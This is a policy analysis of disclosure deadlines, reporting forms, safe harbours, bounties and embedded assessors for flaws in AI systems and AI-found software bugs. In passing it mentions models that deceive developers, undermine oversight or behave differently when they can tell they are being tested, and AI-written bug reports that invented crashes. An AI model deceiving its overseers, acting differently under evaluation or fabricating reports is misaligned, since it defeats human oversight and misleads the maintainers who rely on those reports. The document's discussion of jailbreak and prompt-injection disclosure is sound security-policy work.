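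The two organisations disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a bug does but not how likely attackers are to find it. In the example above, a more severe bug makes every exposed day worse whichever deadline the reporter chose, so severity alone doesn't favour a shorter deadline. The better argument for Anthropic's split is that vendors already fix severe bugs sooner, so they can meet a 30-day limit more often.

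Anthropic hasn't always kept to its own deadlines. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day limit but still unpublished, and 168 more due to reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious bugs were still overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. If Anthropic reported one of those bugs in mid-May, it would stay secret for about seven months.

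Anthropic understandably hesitated, since publishing would have exposed the users of projects whose volunteers were already overloaded. But a maintainer who remembers the missed dates has less reason to believe the new ones. Project Zero's dates are more believable because it has rarely made exceptions.

### Flaws that need more than 30 days

OpenAI's plan of October 2026 has no fixed limit. It covers critical flaws that affect many products at once, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

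1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix.
2. Organisations that protect many users, such as hosting companies, hear early so they can prepare.
3. Governments join the response.
4. More distributors and operators learn of the flaw once the fix and the publication plan are settled.
5. After the patch comes out, the team publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

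Maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early, based on how much protection an organisation can provide, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The group would revisit the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it or work on the fix stalled. OpenAI is still asking for advice on how long the secrecy should last.

The plan grew out of the work on PHP, which took two months according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. A strict 30-day limit would have made the flaws public about halfway through that work. Wiz's independent discovery shows that waiting was also risky, though in this case the second finder wanted to help too.

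Red Hat wants people to keep control of when flaws are disclosed. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI can't override the need for a process based on human judgement and trust. Red Hat's *Beyond automation* gives examples of what goes wrong without such a process. The people who found a Linux flaw called Copy Fail told the kernel's developers but not the companies that build systems on the kernel. With another flaw, Dirty Frag, a leak forced the researcher to publish before anyone could develop a patch.

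Red Hat needs early notice, so it has an interest in longer embargoes. Its complaint about Copy Fail is still sound, because a company can't ship a fix for a flaw nobody has told it about. Dirty Frag is a less convincing example because, although it shows that leaks are harmful, a long embargo that includes many organisations makes a leak more likely.

### Thousands of reports, few patches

Anthropic publishes figures that show what happens when AI finds bugs faster than people can fix them. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It also used its models to search open-source software for bugs, and it tracks the reports on a public dashboard. The May figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026),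 and the November figures are from the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updates every few weeks.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 (71%) | 3,225 (63%) |

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details that might explain it.

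Many of the reports were new, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. A report sent on 1 November counts as unpatched in the 12% figure, whereas Project Zero's 78% is the share that vendors fixed within 90 days. But by 2 November, all the reports that Anthropic had made by 22 May were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true maximum could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic probably misses some patches released without an advisory. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says that many of its reports duplicated its own earlier ones, and the May total may include some of those duplicates.

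The reports also differ in quality and severity. Anthropic sent 63% of its reports without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms may not be the main problem. Severity seems to matter more. In May, Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports concerned high- or critical-severity bugs, and maintainers had patched 75 of those (14%). They had patched only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Project Zero reports only serious bugs, so its fix rate should be higher.

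The biggest difference is probably who has to fix the bugs. Project Zero reports many of its bugs to Apple, Microsoft and Google, which pay people to fix them. Anthropic's reports went to 680 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Stanley's projects already had a 90-day maximum, but Stanley described their processes as "bursting at the seams".

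Anthropic also wrote in May that severe bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched bugs, and maintainers hadn't patched 86% of the severe ones, so it has the same fault as Vendor A's flattering average.

The dashboard is therefore a poor guide to how a leading AI developer would treat one careful report, but a better guide to what could happen if outsiders used AI to search models for flaws and reported them in bulk. Even a developer with paid staff might then answer most reports but fix few of the flaws.

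Disclosure deadlines don't cover the time before a bug is reported. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The company says many confirmed bugs are still unreported because it lacks the capacity. Its 30-day deadline starts only when the maintainer gets a report, so a bug can wait in Anthropic's queue for months before then. If other people's models can find the same bugs, those in the queue are at risk of being exploited too.

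### How often attackers use what AI finds

Shorter deadlines will make more bugs public before vendors fix them, so the danger depends partly on how many of those bugs attackers would use. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined two lists of vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, 1,061 in total. VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 2.2%), about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

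VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers use. A low overall rate suits that business, because customers then need help picking out the few that matter. Garrity's result is still useful, but it isn't enough to determine how dangerous early publication is. It counts known attacks on bugs that defenders found with AI, and leaves out bugs that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves. Vendors had also patched many of the defenders' finds before the details came out, so the rate for unpatched bugs could be much higher.

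The period was also short. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) points out that the main AI tools for finding bugs arrived only in April and May. For vulnerabilities that attackers did use, the median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. The end of June was therefore too early to tell whether attackers would use a bug published that month. The drop in the median also supports Project Zero's claim that attackers are getting faster.

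But Garrity also reports that, of the 495 vulnerabilities VulnCheck newly listed as exploited, attackers had used 23% on or before the day the CVE record came out, down from 29% in 2025. That share would probably have risen if AI were already helping attackers find many more bugs before defenders published them. Together these results favour Project Zero's gradual cuts over an immediate move to 30 days, though attackers' tools have improved since June.

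### Deadlines for flaws in models

The case for 30 days is strongest for ordinary vulnerabilities in the software around a hosted model, because the developer employs engineers and users usually have nothing to install. In four of the nine dated reports about AI products discussed earlier, the developer fixed the flaw within 30 days. The limit is realistic, though many developers would have to work faster to meet it.

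Keeping the dosing flaw secret protects almost nobody, because attackers have no use for the details. Patients could avoid the danger if they knew which language and drugs were affected. The reporter should give the developer perhaps a week to confirm the problem and then publish a warning, even if the repair will take months. The reporter should withhold only part of the test, so that it can be used to check the repair later.

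Jailbreaks and prompt injections are harder because publishing a working attack may help only attackers, and the developer may have no complete fix. Project Zero's new rule offers half of a solution. Since "fixed" is often a matter of percentages for a model, it makes sense to have a date that doesn't depend on whether the two sides agree about it. But the reporter doesn't have to publish everything on that date. These limits are judgements, since nobody has tested deadlines on model flaws:

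| Kind of flaw | Time limit | What the reporter publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability in the product's ordinary code | 30 days | Full details |
| Harmful answers with no attacker involved | About a week | A warning, the error rate and most of the test |
| Jailbreak or prompt injection with no full fix | 30 days for a first defence, 90 for a measured result | The effect, the affected versions and the success rates, but no working attack |
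| The same flaw in several developers' models | One date for all of them, no later than day 90 | The same, with each developer's response |

Reporters could announce that a flaw exists much sooner. In 2025 Project Zero began naming the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline about a week after making a report. Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", since it included no technical details. A similar notice about a model could say that someone had reported a way past its safeguards against cyberattacks. Customers couldn't repair the model, but they could ask the developer about the report, which would make it harder for the developer to ignore.

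A reporter who withholds the attack also needs a way to prove later what the report contained. Anthropic's dashboard does this with a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but anyone who later receives the document can check that it matches. If the document is a short prompt, someone could guess it and use the hash to confirm the guess, so reporters should add random text before computing the hash. A hash doesn't prove that the attack works, so a trusted outsider would still have to test it.

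Success rates are more informative than a notice but riskier to publish. The reporter could publish the attack's success rate before the repair, after it, and on rewordings the developer hasn't seen. If the last figure is still high on day 90, readers will know that the repair was shallow but not how to get past it. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and an attacker who read that translated prompts still work would know where to start. The public version should describe what the attack achieves and leave out the method, because a full description of an attack with no fix could do lasting harm.

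Transferable flaws need a common disclosure date because the first developer to repair its model, or to talk about the repair, may alert attackers to the flaw in the other models. Each extra organisation that knows about the flaw also makes a leak more likely. If 12 developers each have a 3% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 31%. Waiting for the slowest developer would be a mistake, though, since in the Whisper Leak case several providers still hadn't answered after months of reminders.

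Anthropic handles flaws that affect many parties differently when it reports them than when it receives the reports. When it finds a vulnerability pattern that affects many software projects, it aims to tell all of them before publishing, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks outsiders who find a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. An older Anthropic statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for a process for developers to tell one another about serious risks in their models.

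### The deadlines developers accept for themselves

Anthropic's 30-day limit doesn't apply to reports about its own products. In its policy for those reports, the company asks outsiders to tell nobody about a vulnerability until it notifies them in writing. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but sets no deadline for fixing the flaw or letting the reporter publish. Its May 2026 bounty terms on HackerOne have the same restriction on disclosure. Both documents exclude jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says, though the company accepts reports of those by email.

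OpenAI (2025) similarly asks people not to publicise a vulnerability in its products while it works on a fix, and offers to agree a publication date once it has a fix or a sufficient defence. A slow repair extends the secrecy. The company is fairly consistent, because OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) doesn't set strict deadlines for other vendors either. But OpenAI reserves the right to publish if a vendor hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence", and its request to outsiders includes no such exception.

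Both companies could reply that a leaked flaw in a popular chatbot might affect millions of people at once. That would justify a short wait, but a company that can update its product centrally should need less time than a volunteer developer whose users must install each patch. Google has gone further than either company on ordinary software, because Project Zero holds Google's own products to the same disclosure deadlines as everyone else's.

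Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But its promise not to sue covers people who follow its policy, and the company decides who has done so. A researcher who gave Anthropic the same 30 days it gives a volunteer maintainer, then published without written notice from the company, could lose that protection.

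## Which institutions would improve developers' response

The company that judges whether a researcher acted in good faith usually also decides which reports to accept, how serious they are and when the finder may publish. Several institutions could limit that control or help the company use it better, including a shared report form backed by a coordination centre, legal protection for researchers (safe harbours), payment for reports (bounties), and outside assessors who work inside the company. Software companies have long experience with coordinators, safe harbours and bounties, but very little with such assessors.

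### A shared form and a coordination centre

Every channel for reporting AI flaws has a different form. The FLARE-AI paper (Longpre et al.) compares 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports.

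Eight of the systems, including security forms at all three developers, have a process for coordinating with other organisations, but it isn't clear how much developers use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw.

The forms also leave out facts developers say they need. To reproduce a flaw, a developer must know the model's version and whether the finder reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or soon will, although recipients called this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

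Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about a better form for reporting flaws. People who report flaws wanted it short, but people who receive reports wanted it detailed. The compromise has six required fields and up to 30 in total, with the extra ones shown only when relevant. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

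Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from four developers, and that a start-up the researcher has never heard of has built a shopping assistant on one of those models.

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last would bring up directions to specialist authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. Here the answers are no, yes and no, so the system treats the flaw as a vulnerability.
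2. The researcher describes the jailbreak once, lists the models and versions, and adds how often it worked on each and when the details will become public.
3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard file and suggests recipients, such as the four developers and CERT/CC. The researcher can remove any of them. By default the system keeps no copy.
4. CERT/CC's staff review the report. If they take the case, they contact the developers, look for other products with the same weakness, such as the shopping assistant, and arrange the timing of publication.

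Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI in July 2026 as a demonstration that sent reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Researchers would have to send the file to any others themselves. CERT/CC is a confirmed recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage its cases.

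Longpre and colleagues' partners include MITRE, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They write that several of these partners have committed to connecting to FLARE-AI, but advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to act on the reports it collects. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or gets flaws fixed sooner, and they leave both questions to future research.

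Software vendors patched flaws faster when CERT/CC handled them, which suggests that a coordinator would help more than a reporting form. A coordinator can check a report, find the right engineer and keep following up. Longpre and Appel want an AI disclosure centre that would also pass reports to data suppliers, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also grade each one's severity against a common standard. Developers now grade reports about their own models, often by criteria they don't publish.

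Independent grading would address the disputes over severity that Gleave describes from experience. It could also help with the dosing flaw. FLARE-AI would accept a report of that flaw, probably as a hazard if nobody had been harmed yet, but CERT/CC might not because it deals with security.

A centre like this needs skilled staff, which CERT/CC is already short of. A shared store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues avoid this risk in FLARE-AI by not storing reports centrally, but a coordinator that manages cases for months has to keep its reports.

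The US government may provide some of the infrastructure. A bill introduced on 18 June 2026 and referred to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9333 (119th) Bill Overview*) would have the standards agency NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). The government also has a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities that AI finds. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that officials had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

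### Legal protection and a reply

Some researchers know where to send a report but are afraid to do so. The best survey evidence on this fear is about ten years old. In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought together companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to discuss disclosure. A working group from these discussions surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 technology companies, and 60% of the researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor.

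But the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* also reports that 92% of the researchers generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. The group concluded that legal fear was not a barrier in itself but might change how people chose to disclose. The survey probably understates how often legal fear prevents disclosure, because the group promoted it online and through its members' contacts and expected most respondents to have dealt with disclosure before. Someone who found one flaw and told nobody for fear of a lawsuit was unlikely to fill it in.

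The researchers' answers about what they wanted from vendors may be more useful to AI developers:

| What researchers expected or experienced | Share |
|---|---|
| Expected to hear when the vendor had resolved the issue | 95% |
| Had received such a notice | 58% |
| Expected regular communication in return for a report | 70% |
| Expected at least an acknowledgement of their contribution | 53% |
| Expected payment | 15% |

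More than a quarter of the researchers surveyed had published a vulnerability because a vendor missed a response deadline, and another 20% had considered it. Yet among those who expected a timeline for fixes, only 18% thought vendors should meet it regardless of the bug's circumstances. Many would apparently have waited longer if the vendor had explained the delay. An AI developer could therefore prevent some early publication by writing back, which costs less than a bounty and needs no new law.

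Only a third of the companies surveyed considered their suppliers' procedures for handling vulnerabilities or required suppliers to have them. AI start-ups should give these procedures more attention if their products depend on another company's model, because they can't repair that model themselves.

A safe harbour directly addresses researchers' fear of punishment, but many AI companies don't offer one, and existing ones may not cover the research that most needs it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage rules. Since many security policies exclude jailbreaks, the safe harbours in those policies may not protect people who look for jailbreaks. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets raise concerns about terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic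 data collection". A company could interpret a ban on "automatic data collection" as forbidding a script that asks a chatbot 200 questions about drug doses.

A company's promise also binds only that company. A researcher whose jailbreak works on four developers' models needs a promise from each, and even then a prosecutor could bring charges. Cohen and Sherrets write that HackerOne has supported a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research. It has also urged the US Justice Department to extend its protections for security researchers to people who study AI. HackerOne has a commercial interest in these changes, since its business depends on people feeling safe to test its clients' products, but researchers do face legal risks that company promises don't remove.

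State legislators have focused on developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that none of the ten advanced AI bills it examines contains a safe harbour for security research that uses AI. A Michigan bill would require large developers to treat model-assisted cyberattacks as a critical risk. A cautious developer might respond by blocking anyone whose requests look like hacking, including a researcher checking a system for weaknesses.

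People who test a model's own safeguards send requests that look like an attacker's, which creates the main drawback of a safe harbour. If a developer could never suspend a suspicious account, attackers would call themselves researchers. A reasonable policy would let the developer suspend the account immediately, give the researcher a quick review by someone outside the company, and restore access if the research followed the rules.

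### What bounties buy

Bounties are meant to persuade people to look for flaws and report them to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel for reporting it. Payment seems to matter less to people who already have a flaw to report. Few researchers in the NTIA survey expected payment, and Microsoft got plenty of reports before it offered bounties. A bounty would probably make the most difference to which products people choose to examine, but the survey didn't cover whether money affected that choice.

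Good evidence of how many extra valid reports a bounty brings in is hard to find, but there is more on what happens to reports afterwards. Ayala and Garcia, in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. Huntr switched its focus to AI projects in 2023 and offered higher rewards for flaws in them. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI vulnerabilities, compared with 99.7% of those in other software. Reviewing an AI report took 86 days on average.

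The most common type of AI vulnerability was path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the permitted folder. Programmers have known how to correct this ordinary coding error for decades, so it is doubtful that the low fix rate is due to the complexity of AI vulnerabilities, as Ayala and Garcia claim. The comparison with other software is also uneven. Those reports came from projects with disclosures in 2021 to 2023, so maintainers had more time to fix them, and a fix rate of 99.7% is so high that the platform may have published few unfixed ones. Still, huntr paid finders, and it paid maintainers who wrote a fix when the finder hadn't supplied one. If half the AI vulnerabilities stayed open anyway, paying for reports is not enough to get flaws repaired.

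Bounties can also attract more reports than a project can read. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes polite, confident reports written by AI about flaws that didn't exist. In one report, the function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. Curl ended its bounty and left HackerOne on 1 February 2026.

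The reports kept coming, but by October Stenberg was describing large volumes of high-quality ones. Many concerned harmless bugs, and some were duplicates because several people had run the same tools. Each report still took hours or days to assess, and the better ones took longer. Ending the payments may have improved the reports by discouraging people who sent in nonsense, but AI tools were also getting better, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each change contributed.

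A bounty can backfire. In a hypothetical case, a developer has enough staff to examine 100 reports a month and takes them in random order.

| | Reports a month | Genuine reports | Genuine reports examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Bounty | 400 | 60 | 15 |
| Bounty, after a filter removes half the false reports | 230 | 60 | 26 |

The bounty more than doubles the number of genuine reports, but the developer examines fewer of them than it did without a bounty. With a good filter, it examines only slightly more. It would need to more than double its staff to benefit fully. A developer that announces a large reward should therefore budget for people to read the reports and pay only for confirmed, previously unreported flaws. A shared form can help with sorting, but AI tools can fill it in too. Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports could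 flood it.

Another drawback of some AI bounties is secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but only through programmes that researchers must apply to join. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw, so a bounty could prevent the sharing that a coordination centre exists to arrange.

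The developers have a good reason to want working prompts about weapons kept secret. That reason doesn't apply to describing a flaw in general terms after it is fixed, or to privately warning another affected developer, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to allow both. A researcher who won't sign may have no good alternative. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, evidence of a jailbreak that included model responses about building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

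### Assessors inside the company

An outsider usually can't see how a developer trained its model, what its monitoring missed or why it closed a report. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with employee-like access under an agreement, may be able to see these things. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests on a finished model miss dangers that arise while the developer is using the model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

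In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, access to its internal tools, company equipment and a place to work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing information that would help attackers or competitors. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that the company can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

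OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each group's own work in more detail.

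| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Limited to an agreed scope for each group |
| Work | Risk assessments | Apollo: six people for four months, on whether models undermine oversight. Transluce: six weeks, on OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Each group publishes independently, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
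| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

OpenAI's terms for the pilot are narrower than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also says the pilot falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. One useful term lets Apollo explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers will have some idea of what it couldn't examine.

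The right to publish findings is less useful if the developer can redact the evidence for them. On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White declined to give the committee the full report, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

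That study began two months before Anthropic announced its terms for the six assessors, and it concerned the pace of research, an unusually sensitive subject. A developer might redact much less from a report about a flaw. But the case shows why an assessor needs the right to say how much the developer removed. Without METR's statement, readers wouldn't have known how much of the best evidence was missing.

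Assessors also depend on the developer for access to its models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But an assessor whose work relies on access has a reason to avoid a dispute that might end it. Even under the EU's code of practice, the developer chooses its evaluators. It would be safer if a regulator or another independent body chose the assessors and decided whether to renew their access.

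The work is expensive. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which will pay for risk assessments and much other research. In two security incidents this year, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A group with access to several developers' secrets will remain an attractive target.

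Evidence from software supports embedding only indirectly. Developers fixed more of the findings that programmes had checked first, and personal contacts often revived a stalled report. The UK AI Security Institute's weekly meetings with OpenAI also suggest that trust and regular contact help.

A few trusted assessors can't replace thousands of outside reporters. METR's November study used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and a team of that size would probably miss the dosing flaw. Neither Apollo's nor Transluce's pilot covers what happens to outsiders' reports. A developer might also cite its assessors to justify neglecting everyone else.

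Assessors could help outsiders more by checking the reports that the developer rejected. Suppose a developer rejects 1,000 reports in a year and its assessors examine 100 of them at random. If they judge that 20 deserved action, then probably between 13% and 29% of all the rejected reports did, or roughly 130 to 290. The assessors could publish that estimate without revealing any of the flaws. They could also rerun old attacks on new models to see whether earlier fixes still work.

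Assessors would need rules for handling flaws they find themselves. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is a sensible start: it gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that have a feasible fix, and treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. The dosing flaw would fall into the second category.

### Where each institution could help

| Stage | Common failure | What could help |
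|---|---|---|
| Deciding to report | The finder fears a lawsuit or ban, or has no reason to spend the time | Safe harbour for fear, bounties for time |
| Reaching the right people | The finder tells one developer when several are affected | A shared form and a coordination centre |
| Acceptance | The developer closes a valid report or plays down its severity | Independent grading, and assessors who check rejected reports |
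| Repair | The flaw stays open or returns | Assessors who test the repair |
| Publication | A confidentiality agreement or an open-ended wait keeps the flaw secret | A coordinator that sets a date, and a safe harbour that covers publication |

Repair has the weakest institutional support. An assessor can report that a fix has failed, but can't make the developer pay for a better one. For the dosing flaw, getting the report accepted is the greater obstacle. The finder knows which company made the chatbot and may have little to fear from it, but the company could still reply that wrong answers are out of scope. A bounty wouldn't change that reply unless it covered harmful answers, but an independent grader could at least record that the report was valid.
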